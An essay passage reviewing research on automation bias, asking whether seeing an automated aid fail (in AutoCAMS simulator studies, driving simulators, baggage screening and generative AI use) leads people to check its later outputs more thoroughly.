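High automation bias among the people who trained with misses may mean only that this training did not improve their checking of diagnoses. They had not seen a wrong diagnosis in training, but neither had the people who trained with the fully reliable system, so both groups had equally little reason to expect one. Training with misses could also have reduced checking, since people might conclude that the system's weakness is missing problems and that its diagnoses must be sound, but the high bias can be explained without assuming this.

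The researchers also found that automation bias led to many more operator errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Wickens and colleagues had also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy more than missing advice, but their participants could see that the advice was missing. Here the system failed to detect the fault at all, and wrong diagnoses still led to more errors. Training with misses also does not prepare people for wrong diagnoses, so a trainer who has time for only one kind of failure has some reason to choose wrong diagnoses. The choice would be different if an undetected fault did far more damage than a wrong repair.

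The three kinds of training also left participants with different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test. Omission errors also converged in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. In both cases, people with different histories became more alike once they had experienced the same failures. However, the groups whose trust converged may still have checked the system to different degrees, since people can trust a system equally without checking it equally.

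### Does distrust spread?

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) most directly challenges the idea that operators learn separate lessons from different kinds of failure. In two experiments with a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray asked operators to rate their trust in the automation and recorded how the operators used it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same system or to other systems.

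AFIRA's alarm and its diagnosis look like two functions of one component, so Muir and Moray's finding suggests that a miss should have lowered trust in the diagnoses too. Bahner and colleagues describe the 2006 result as a clear contrast with that finding.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads between functions comes from trust ratings. Bahner and colleagues reported only measures from log files, so they were inferring from behaviour when they suggested that users may develop different levels of trust in different functions. Participants who had experienced misses might have trusted AFIRA's diagnoses less but still checked them no more than before. Operators learn from a miss that looking at the gauges in quiet periods can be useful, but they may only see the value of checking a diagnosis when one turns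 out to be wrong.

This explanation fits poorly with another of Muir and Moray's findings, that operators monitored automation more when they trusted it less. If distrust had spread to AFIRA's diagnoses, the participants would be expected to check them at least somewhat more. They may instead have seen the alarm and the diagnosis as separate components. AutoCAMS has a master alarm as well as AFIRA's message, and participants who saw the two as separate would have had no reason to blame the diagnosis when the alarm failed to sound. In that case the two sets of results would agree. This remains a guess, because nobody asked the participants how they divided up the system.

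Other researchers have found that distrust spreads further than Muir and Moray reported. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated the flight of an unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system (system-wide trust) rather than judging each aid on its own record (component-specific trust).

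System-wide trust leads people to check the wrong aids. Suppose one aid is right 95 percent of the time and another 65 percent, and a person treats both as right 80 percent of the time. This person will check the good aid more than necessary and the bad one too little. According to the theory described in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, an unreliable aid lowers trust in the aids near it. This implies that a good aid also raises trust in a bad one beside it.

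Differences between the tasks could explain why Keller and Rice's participants treated two aids as one, while the students in Berlin treated two functions of one aid separately. Keller and Rice's aids did the same job on neighbouring gauges, so people could easily forget which one had made a particular error, especially while they were busy with the tracking task. In AutoCAMS, a miss and a wrong diagnosis are different events with different consequences, and a person has only a few to remember. If this explanation is right, people should learn separate lessons from failures that are distinctive and rare, and one general lesson from failures that are similar and frequent. An experiment could test this with two similar aids that fail in conspicuously different ways.

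Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still describe it as unresolved whether people who lose trust in one automated component also lose trust in others. For example, if a car's adaptive cruise control performs badly, some drivers may lose trust only in the cruise control, while others may also lose trust in automated subsystems that have worked properly.

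### Well-aimed learning or a gap in protection

Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to distinguish between an aid's functions. They call this ability "functional specificity", a term from Lee and See, and describe it as a precondition for appropriate trust. Checking takes time away from other tasks, so it makes sense to check most where the aid has proved weakest.

The participants' own experience supports this view. By the last fault of the test, AFIRA had missed four of the 23 faults encountered by those who had trained with misses, and had correctly diagnosed the other 19. From this record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 5 chance that AFIRA misses the next fault, but only a 1 in 21 chance that its next diagnosis is wrong. Someone who counted failures would therefore monitor more closely when AFIRA reported no fault, but would see no new reason to check its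 diagnoses.

This calculation assumes that a miss reveals nothing about the diagnoses, but in many real systems it would, because the alarm and the diagnosis depend on the same sensors. If a flow sensor is stuck at its normal value, the system may fail to detect a blocked valve one day and identify the wrong valve as blocked the next. An operator who knows this should check diagnoses somewhat more after a miss. How much one kind of failure should increase checking for other kinds therefore depends on how the aid works, which users often don't know.

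Checking only the function that failed more closely is also a poor response when a function that has not yet failed can do serious harm. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants left an average of 40 percent of the relevant readings unopened despite the warning. Participants who had not trained with misses also left readings unopened, so that training did not cause the problem. But a trainer who saw how well the group trained with misses caught the first one might assume that its members were now careful in general, even though three-quarters of all participants later accepted a wrong diagnosis.

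Bahner and colleagues recommend training people with failures of every function the aid performs. This is easy for AFIRA, because a trainer only has to add a few wrong diagnoses to a few misses. It becomes harder when an aid performs more functions, and trainers cannot rehearse unforeseen failures. Operators will have to rely on their general caution when such failures occur, and training with one kind of failure did not noticeably increase that caution in these experiments.

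## Whether more checking catches more errors, and how much checking is enough

Showing people an aid's failures is worthwhile only if the extra checking this prompts helps them catch errors. In one AutoCAMS experiment, the people who spotted a wrong diagnosis had checked far more than the others all along. In another, most of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

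### Earlier checking and catching a wrong diagnosis

In the study of misses by Bahner and colleagues, 17 of the 23 participants followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. On the first nine faults, which AFIRA had diagnosed correctly, these 17 had an average verification score of 0.49, compared with 0.89 for the six who caught the error.

The more thorough checking came first, so catching the error cannot have caused it, but a better understanding of the faults may have caused both. A student who understands how a leak differs from a blockage knows which readings to open and also recognises a value that doesn't fit. A trainer could get a weaker student to open the same readings, but that student would still understand them less well. In that case, raising the student's score from 0.49 to 0.89 would help less than the difference between the two groups suggests.

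General diligence might also explain the correlation, although the six who caught the error had not watched the system detectably more closely in quiet periods.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the 88 participants encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone encountered one at the end. Of the 44 people who had encountered the early failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. So the early failure probably helped people avoid a later error.

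It is less clear that extra checking was the reason. Manzey and colleagues report a comparison of checking only for the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure. The group with an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings and the other group opened 92.0 percent, yet almost the same number of people followed the final wrong diagnosis (2 of 22 and 3 of 22). Most of the benefit came from the two groups whose checking was not compared. These groups had only five correct diagnoses before the final failure, and the wrong diagnosis was followed by 0 of 22 people who had an early failure and 6 of 22 who did not.

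The numbers are too small to conclude that the benefit disappears after 20 correct diagnoses. But they don't fully support the argument that failures make people check more and that the extra checks prevent errors, because the experiment's evidence for the first claim comes mainly from different people than its evidence for the second.

Skipping readings also did not usually lead to an error. Manzey and colleagues note that almost all the participants who had not experienced an earlier automation failure skipped some checks, but only a minority of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

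### Opening a reading without taking it in

In all three experiments, some people checked completely and still followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 18 of 42 | 7 people | 11 people |
| Manzey and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 11 of 88 | 6 people | 5 people |

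In Experiment 1, 24 people caught the error. Even if all 24 had checked completely, 11 of the 35 complete checks would have missed the error, so complete checks failed at least 31 percent of the time. The same calculation for Experiment 2 gives a failure rate of at least 6 percent.

Incomplete checks explain most of the errors in the study of misses, where participants opened only about 60 percent of the relevant readings. They explain fewer of the errors in Experiment 1, where participants opened more than 90 percent of the necessary readings. More checking should therefore help most when people check little, and those who already open nearly every reading have to improve in some other way.

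The log files from Experiment 1 suggest that catching an error may depend on how long people spend on each reading. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis and those who followed it did not differ significantly in the share of necessary readings they opened. While AFIRA was correct, the two groups also spent about the same time per reading. When it gave the wrong diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who followed it continued at their usual pace.

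Manzey and colleagues infer that the second group looked at the contradictory values without processing them. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something while looking straight at it. People who had noticed the conflict and decided to trust AFIRA anyway would probably have paused over it. The readings were also not too hard to understand, since the participants were well trained and 13 of the 14 people without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

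These results don't show that operators should simply spend longer on each reading. The people who caught the error may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd. They also had to work out the correct diagnosis, which takes time however carefully they read the first value. The groups had worked at the same pace beforehand, so a supervisor could not have predicted from their earlier speed who would miss the error.

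In Experiment 2, the researchers tested the explanation more directly by questioning participants about their checks right after the final wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 people who had followed AFIRA, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The other had opened them all and knew that they contradicted AFIRA, but could give no clear reason for following it.

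Three of the four with faulty recall said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. A standard flow would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related to each other, although the log file showed he had opened both. By contrast, Reichenbach and colleagues, who first reported the experiment, found that only 4 of the 77 people who caught the error could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

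Poor recall does not prove that these people never took in the values. People are more likely to remember a number if they notice that it contradicts a diagnosis, so these people may have read the values, missed the contradiction and then forgotten them. The three who remembered a standard flow may have paid some attention to the gauge but seen what AFIRA's diagnosis had led them to expect. Manzey and colleagues favour inattention, and the unchanged reading speed in Experiment 1 fits that view, but four people are too few to rule out an effect of expectation.

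Professionals also look at information without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still made errors about which mode it was in. So the problem does not seem limited to students working with an unfamiliar spacecraft.

### Which errors a failure could prevent

An operator can follow an aid's wrong advice after skipping a reading needed to check it, opening the reading without taking it in, or understanding the reading but choosing the aid's advice over it. Experiencing a failure might affect each of these differently.

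The evidence is best for skipped readings. In Experiment 2, people who had encountered an early failure opened more of the necessary readings. When the problem is skipped readings, a failure can help just by making people open more of them.

A failure might also make people read more attentively. People who have seen only correct diagnoses have never opened a reading that contradicted AFIRA, so checking can become a routine in which they expect the values to match. Once they have encountered a wrong diagnosis, they have seen that the values can disagree with it. This is plausible, but the researchers do not say how many of the six, four and one had encountered an earlier failure.

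Their published totals still allow a rough comparison. Only two of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis had encountered an earlier failure. The other nine must include at least four of the six who checked incompletely and at least three of the five who checked completely, so both kinds of error were more common among people without an earlier failure. But the difference in errors after complete checks could be as small as three people to two, which is very weak evidence that failures make people more attentive.

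The time measurements are also inconclusive. Reichenbach and colleagues found no difference in verification time between the groups with and without an early failure, but they measured it only on correct diagnoses. In Experiment 1, reading times differed only when AFIRA was wrong. A failure could therefore make people more alert to conflicts without slowing them down when the diagnosis is correct.

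Whether people side with the aid despite contradictory evidence probably depends most on trust. An operator who thinks AFIRA is almost never wrong may suspect a faulty gauge when a reading contradicts its diagnosis. A failure lowers trust, so it should make people give more weight to the readings. In Experiment 2, however, trust recovered over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses, while checking stayed high. If trust determines whether people believe AFIRA or the readings, they might keep opening every reading long after they have gone back to believing AFIRA. The experiment could not test this because only one of its 88 participants clearly sided with AFIRA against the readings.

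Trainers should be careful about using a verification score as their target, since operators can raise it just by clicking. Asking operators what a reading shows and whether it fits the diagnosis would better test whether they had checked.

### The optimal rate of checking

Checking an automated aid every time may not be worth the attention it takes. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers can call an operator complacent only if the operator checks less than the optimal amount. They called sampling information at the optimal rate "eutactic". Someone with several instruments to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time and will miss some failures even with the best possible division of attention, so a missed failure is not proof of complacency.

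Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their further objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design. In AutoCAMS, for example, students skipped some checks because clicking to see each reading took effort. If the gauges were always visible, the same students would probably check more, even with the same opinion of AFIRA.

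Manzey and colleagues used a complete check as their standard, but whether a complete check is worth making depends on how often the aid is wrong, how much harm an error does, and what else the operator could do with the time.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where automation handled one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When applied to existing data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less so. On this analysis, complacency did not cause their poor detection of failures.

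The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, which is surprising because one might expect people to check a reliable system less. The result could make sense if looking at the gauge takes little effort relative to the harm of missing a failure, since frequent looks would then be worthwhile at any of the reliability levels. It may not apply to an aid like AFIRA, where a complete check can take several readings and an intervention in the system.

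### Two cases

For an aid that gives a diagnosis, a simple rule is to check when the expected harm a check prevents outweighs the time and effort of checking. That expected harm is the chance that the aid is wrong, times the chance that the check would reveal the error, times the harm of following the wrong advice.

Suppose an aid errs once in 1,000 outputs, and a complete check takes 20 seconds and always reveals an error. An operator who checks everything spends 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, for each error caught. That is too long if a wrong repair leads only to ten minutes of manual control, but worthwhile if it could suffocate the crew. If checks are no more dependable than in Experiment 1, where at most 69 percent of complete checks revealed the error, the time per error caught rises to at least eight hours.

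Suppose the operator sees this aid fail for the first time on its 1,000th output. By Laplace's rule of succession, their estimate of the chance of an error should roughly double, from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 501. Checking everything would still take almost three hours per error caught, even if the checks missed nothing. If a wrong repair wastes only ten minutes, an operator who checks every output for months after the failure is checking too much.

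The failure in Experiment 2 was much stronger evidence because it came at the start of the session. After one wrong diagnosis and 20 correct ones, the rule gives a 2 in 23 chance of an error, compared with 1 in 22 after 20 correct diagnoses alone. If each check takes 20 seconds and always works, participants would spend about four minutes per error caught with the early failure and just over seven without it. If a wrong repair wastes ten minutes, both groups should have checked everything, so the group with the early failure was not checking too much, even at 97.4 percent.

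An operator can also check more when more is at stake. It makes sense to check every time when a wrong repair would be hard to reverse, and only occasionally when it would be easy to reverse. An average score would make this operator look half-hearted, even though they always checked the repairs that would be hard to reverse.

Aerossurance describes a similar distinction, which Gemma Innes-Jones proposed in a 2012 conference paper. Some people take a risk because they do not perceive it, and others because they perceive it and find it acceptable. Experiencing a failure should mainly help the first group. An operator who already knows that the aid errs once in 1,000 outputs, and skips checks because the errors have minor consequences, learns little from seeing one.

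The second case is an aid whose fault has since been repaired. Suppose a worn flow sensor caused AFIRA's wrong diagnoses and a technician replaces it. The past failures are now poor evidence about future ones, so the operator should check less, but not immediately, because the technician may have misjudged the cause or introduced a new fault. A sensible operator might check everything for a while, then less as correct diagnoses accumulate.

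We do not know whether people would do this. In Experiment 2, participants who had encountered an early failure did not significantly reduce their checking over 20 correct diagnoses, but nobody had told them that AFIRA had been repaired, so they had no particular reason to check less. If, as the experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests, hearing that an aid can fail has less effect than seeing it fail, then hearing that it has been repaired may also have less effect than remembering the failure. Showing people the repaired aid at work might then have more effect than telling them about the repair.

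### The costs of extra checking

In Experiment 2, the group with an early failure opened more of the necessary readings (97.4 versus 92.0 percent) without taking detectably longer to reach a decision. The extra work was small. For diagnoses that need three readings, it amounts to about one extra reading for every six diagnoses. The result would not apply to an operator who went from checking almost nothing to checking everything.

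Watching for misses takes more work. After training with misses, participants opened extra readings in quiet periods, which would add up to nearly 280 clicks in an hour. When faults are rare, quiet periods make up most of an operator's time, so this extra work continues even when there is no diagnosis to check.

The carbon dioxide log and the communication link could have shown whether the extra checking harmed other work. But neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues, in their second experiment, report how failure experience affected performance on these tasks. The failure-exposure experiments therefore provide no good evidence about whether people neglected their other tasks.

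Experiment 1 provides only weak evidence that spending less time on checks helps people with other tasks. The group whose AFIRA also carried out repairs accepted diagnoses fastest, and this group's record-keeping on the carbon dioxide task improved as soon as they had the aid. The other aided groups improved more slowly. Spending less time on checks may have helped, but AFIRA also freed time by taking over the repairs. Response times to the communication link did not differ significantly between the groups.

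A failure can also lead people to abandon a useful aid instead of checking it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. If an aid is more accurate than its user, someone who abandons it after one mistake will make more errors than someone who follows it without ever checking.

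Later work suggests that this reaction depends on the circumstances. In a 2018 paper, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The findings are compatible, because people may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one err.

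People using AutoCAMS can check each diagnosis and reject only the wrong ones, so they should be less tempted to abandon the aid than people facing an all-or-nothing choice between forecasters. Still, some participants who had encountered a failure might have ignored AFIRA and diagnosed each fault themselves, which would also have raised their verification scores. The decision times suggest that not many did. In Experiment 1, participants took considerably longer to diagnose faults without AFIRA than with it, so if many people in Experiment 2 had abandoned it after the early failure, their group should have been slower than the other group, but it was not.

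## Drivers, baggage screeners and users of generative AI

Outside simulated process control, evidence on whether a failure makes people check more afterwards is limited and partly contradictory. In one driving experiment, people watched the road more only while the automation was malfunctioning. Research on generative AI (chatbots and other programs that produce text, images or code) mostly measures how much people use a tool or how much they say they check it.

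### Drivers during and after a failure

For a driver, checking means watching the road while the automation is in control, and how much watching is required depends on the type of automation. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the whole time. With conditional automation, the driver may do something else, such as watch a video, but must take over when the car signals and is also supposed to notice serious failures.

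*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested 40 drivers in a simulator with conditional automation. Each made three 15-minute drives along the same 33 kilometres of motorway and could watch YouTube on a tablet. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Both swerves came within the first 10 kilometres for some drivers and after the 21st for the others.

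Drivers monitored more as soon as a failure began and less as soon as it ended. Their trust, which they rated from 1 to 7 at eight points in each drive, fell immediately but recovered slowly. The researchers had expected monitoring to return to normal slowly too.

This is almost the opposite of the AutoCAMS result, in which trust recovered while checking stayed high. It also doesn't count as the same effect, because the AutoCAMS effect concerns what people do once the aid is working again. A driver who looks up when the car swerves is reacting to the swerve, and would probably do so whatever they thought of the automation.

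The difference may come from how easy the failures are to notice. A swerve is obvious, so a driver can reasonably expect to notice the next one without watching for it, but an operator has to open the readings to tell a wrong AFIRA diagnosis from a correct one. Watching the road also means giving up the video for the rest of the drive, whereas checking AFIRA takes a few clicks per fault.

The result is harder to interpret because the drivers had already seen the automation behave imperfectly. In the second drive, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, in heavy rain and with part of the drivers' payment supposedly at stake. They monitored more in that drive than in the first, but the rain and the money could explain the increase as well as the drifting could. If the drifting had made them permanently more watchful, they would have started the third drive already monitoring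 more, and a quick return to that level would hide a lasting effect.

For about five minutes in the middle of the third drive, one group had experienced the swerves and the other had not. Comparing how much the two groups watched the road during those minutes would be better than comparing the same drivers before and after a swerve, because it would be closer to the AutoCAMS experiments.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) followed drivers for longer. In two simulator studies with a total of 45 people, each participant drove a 25-minute city commute five times, a day or two apart. In the first study, the partial automation handled everything on the normal route. In the second, it sometimes reached a limit and switched off, with a message and a sound four seconds beforehand prompting the driver to take over. Cameras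 recorded where the drivers looked.

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that these limits kept drivers monitoring and improved how they intervened. The researchers had considered the possibility that drivers who get a warning every time might learn to wait for the next one instead of watching the road.

The result suggests that experience of an automated system's weaknesses can affect checking over several days. But a limit that the car announces correctly is not an error, and is closer to the missing advice in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, where people could see that they had no advice. The two driving studies also had different participants, which may explain some of the difference. In both studies, the car warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty, which limited how inattentive they could become.

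Drivers in both studies also faced a silent failure, in which the display showed the automation as active but the car did not respond properly to traffic. Nkusi and colleagues call the number of critical responses alarming, even though the car warned drivers about looking away. Experience of announced limits may therefore help drivers without preparing them well for unannounced failures.

### Driving studies that measure trust

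Other driving studies show that failures change what people say about automation, but leave open whether people watch it more closely. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, analysed data from 50 people who each completed four short simulated drives. In every drive, the automated car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. The share of people who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 percent before the drives to 28 percent afterwards.

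One question in that survey comes close to measuring checking. It asked whether participants could confidently focus on other activities instead of monitoring the driving environment, and agreement fell substantially. The answers still only describe what participants said they would do. Correa-Jullian and colleagues suggest counting takeovers as a later step, which would show whether people acted on their lower trust. Every participant also experienced the failures, so there was no comparison group to show how much trust would have fallen after four uneventful drives in the same simulator.

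Stated trust can change quickly. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants rated their trust over a sequence of 20 videos. Their ratings shifted sharply at a video in which the automation failed and again at the next one without a failure. Participants had nothing to monitor or take over, so the experiment provides no evidence about checking. But it suggests that a trust rating taken right after a failure may reflect what the person just saw more than a settled opinion.

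How obvious the failure is also affects trust. *Under pressure* compared a ransomware attack on an automated car's screen, which was impossible to overlook, with a silent failure of the car's turn signals. Drivers who took back control after a failure trusted the car less than when nothing had failed, and the ransomware reduced trust more. The paper suggests that people busy with another task are more likely to miss a silent failure. If so, trust may have been higher after the turn signal failure because some drivers did not notice it.

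### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, sometimes with an automated aid, software that marks suspicious areas. A screener checks the aid by examining the image independently of the marks. Real threats are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing a bomb. Everyday work therefore gives screeners little feedback about their own accuracy or the software's.

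Airports use threat image projection to make up for this. The system inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, a message shows that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it. Supervisors can use the results to assess each screener's performance, and the planted threats give screeners something to find during long periods without real ones.

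This resembles the AutoCAMS training, in which experimenters also planted rare events and told people afterwards how they had done. But the events planted in that training were failures of the aid, whereas a planted threat tests the screener. A screener who misses a planted gun has a reason to look harder at every bag, but learns nothing about whether the software can be trusted. To learn that, they would have to see the software leave a dangerous bag unmarked or mark a harmless one, and find out that it was wrong.

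Suppose the system adds a gun to the image after the software has analysed it. The software does not mark the gun, so a screener who spots it seems to have found a miss. Then the message appears, and the screener learns that there was no gun in the bag. They therefore have no good reason to change their opinion of the aid.

Planted threats also make targets more frequent, which by itself makes them easier to find. If screeners catch more threats where airports use threat image projection, the reason could be the higher frequency, the feedback, or the knowledge that a supervisor will see the score. Each of these can improve detection without changing how screeners treat the software.

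To test the effect, researchers would have to plant software errors in some screeners' work but not in others', then record how both groups inspect later bags. They would need to measure how long screeners look at unmarked areas after the software has missed a weapon, and how they examine marked areas after it has raised a false alarm. It would be better to run the test in a training room, because planted errors at a working checkpoint might teach screeners to ignore software that is usually right.

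### Errors that reduce the use of an AI tool

The clearest experiment on the effect of generative AI errors measures use of the tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong, depending on the group. Participants guessed whether the tool would succeed before seeing each result, and they saw a summary of its errors at the end.

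They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram from their instructions. For each task, the experimenters drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth, because bidding less risks missing a good deal and bidding more risks overpaying.

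Seeing more errors modestly reduced participants' bids to use the tool, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had taken the tool's record as their own chance of success and cared only about average earnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. This calculation is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their ability to do so. Still, the result does not look like the overreaction to errors described in research on algorithm aversion.

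None of this shows whether errors lead to more checking. Participants had no output to check while bidding because they did not see the results of their instructions until the end of the study. Use and checking can also change independently. After several errors, one person might use a tool half as often and accept whatever it produces, while another uses it as often as before and tests every answer. An experiment that measures use would show a change only in the first.

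The study also differs from the AutoCAMS experiments in that every participant saw at least one error, so it compares people who experienced few failures with people who experienced more. If the first failure matters most, the largest change may have happened in all three groups.

### What users say about checking

Researchers can ask about checking more directly in surveys, but the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They included an open question about whether, why and how people checked results from generative AI. Of the 890 people who gave valid answers, 75 percent described checking at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said they always did.

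Some respondents said they checked because of past errors. One wrote, "I have been given references that didn't exist", and others said they had found obvious mistakes in answers to simple requests. These accounts fit the idea that people check more after a tool has made mistakes. Other respondents said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. This fits the first feedback loop that Manzey and colleagues described, in which correct outputs build trust and reduce checking.

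Neither kind of account shows that the experience caused the change. Someone who checks often will find more errors, so the checking may have come before the mistakes they remember. People can also be wrong about why they do things, and they might give "I have seen it make mistakes" as a sensible-sounding reason for a habit that came from an employer's rules.

The survey may have encouraged people to say that they check. Just before the question about checking, it asked respondents how often generative AI makes mistakes and what kind. Someone who has just agreed that it gets facts wrong may not want to admit to accepting its answers without checking them. The question also let respondents decide what counted as checking. A quarter of the valid answers mentioned comparing results with other sources, which is checking in the sense used for AutoCAMS. Other respondents described reading the output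 for grammar and tone, which does not fit that definition.

Other surveys report very different figures. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of the plausible falsehoods that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) produce, cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI-generated content. It also cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The surveys covered different people and asked different questions, so none of these percentages reliably estimates how often people check.

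*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) comes closer to connecting errors with checking. The researchers asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about their difficulties with AI tools and whether they compared the tools' answers with other sources. Among the 385 people whose responses they could classify, 91.5 percent of those with "epistemic debt" reported verifying AI answers, compared with 80.8 percent of the rest.

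This comparison does not reliably separate people who have met an error from people who have not. A respondent counted as having epistemic debt if they ticked any of three complaints: that AI gives wrong answers, that it shares misinformation, or that it does not list its sources or explain its reasoning. The last was the most common, and a correct answer without sources is not a failure in the sense used here. The question also covered "challenges and/or concerns", so someone who had only heard that chatbots invent facts could have ticked the first two.

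People who complained that AI misunderstood their language or culture, or that they struggled with prompts, were not significantly more likely to report verifying. This suggests that checking is tied to doubts about accuracy in particular, and that the difference is probably not just due to some people ticking more boxes than others. But the survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether the doubts led to the checking or the checking led to the doubts. It also relied on volunteers, most of them young and well educated.

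Interviews show that a user may respond to a failure by using the tool less, a reaction that a question about checking would miss. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, several participants described verification as part of their routine. One opened several models at once and compared their answers. Another stopped using a model to look for sources after it kept inventing research papers, because sorting the real ones from the fake would take at least as long as searching without it.

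### Experiments that record checks

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured how people checked a language model's answers, by clicking links or searching the web, while making decisions with its help. Some participants saw indications of how uncertain the model was. With one of these displays, people clicked links for about 20 percent of incorrect answers and 12 percent of correct ones. In the baseline version, checking did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

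This evidence concerns whether people check the answer in front of them. An uncertainty display can prompt someone to check a doubtful answer even if the model has never misled them before. The effect found in AutoCAMS would instead change how people check later answers, including correct ones, after they had discovered an error.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to AI systems that organisations use to give information, such as customer-service chatbots and medical assistants. They distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and letting it affect a decision. All 18 studies in their table examined the effect on decisions, but only six examined verification. They describe measures in those six such as error detection, follow-up questions and copying, but don't mention any comparison of a person's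 checking before and after discovering an error.

The review has more evidence on warnings. In one randomised trial, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on whether they took its diagnostic advice. This is consistent with the finding that warnings are a poor substitute for experiencing failures, although the trial had no group that had experienced them. Another study found that people caught more errors when they were told where the AI tended to fail. So people may not always need to experience a failure themselves if a warning is specific enough to tell them where to look.

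None of these studies exposed people to a language model's errors and then logged how they checked its later answers. In a simple, direct test, researchers could let some participants discover an error in an early answer, give everyone the same correct answers afterwards, and compare how many sources each group opened.

### Why the simulator results may not carry over

Even if such a test found an effect, the effect might be weaker in everyday use, where many errors go unnoticed. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, but no similar signal appears when someone puts an invented reference in a report. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11 percent of valid answers mentioned checking results that looked suspicious or contradicted what the person knew. People who rely on such cues will miss the most plausible errors, so they will have little reason to start checking more.

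Chatbots also do more varied work than AFIRA, which had one narrow job. One wrong diagnosis from AFIRA was therefore fairly good evidence about the next. A chatbot might translate a letter, suggest a recipe and summarise a contract. If it invents a reference, users have good reason to check its other references, but it is less clear what the error implies about its translations. If people learn as specifically as the AutoCAMS participants did, they may keep checking references carefully but never check summaries.

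Generative AI also has no fixed set of readings for users to open. They may need only one reliable source to check a date, but checking a summary may require reading the whole document, which is the work they wanted to avoid. When a check takes that long, it may be more sensible to stop using the tool, so a failure that would have increased checking in AutoCAMS might instead reduce use. Checking is also harder to score, because researchers would have to decide what a complete check involves for each answer. It may be easier to score in software development. When an AI agent changes a program, researchers could record which changed files a programmer opens and which tests they run before accepting the work.

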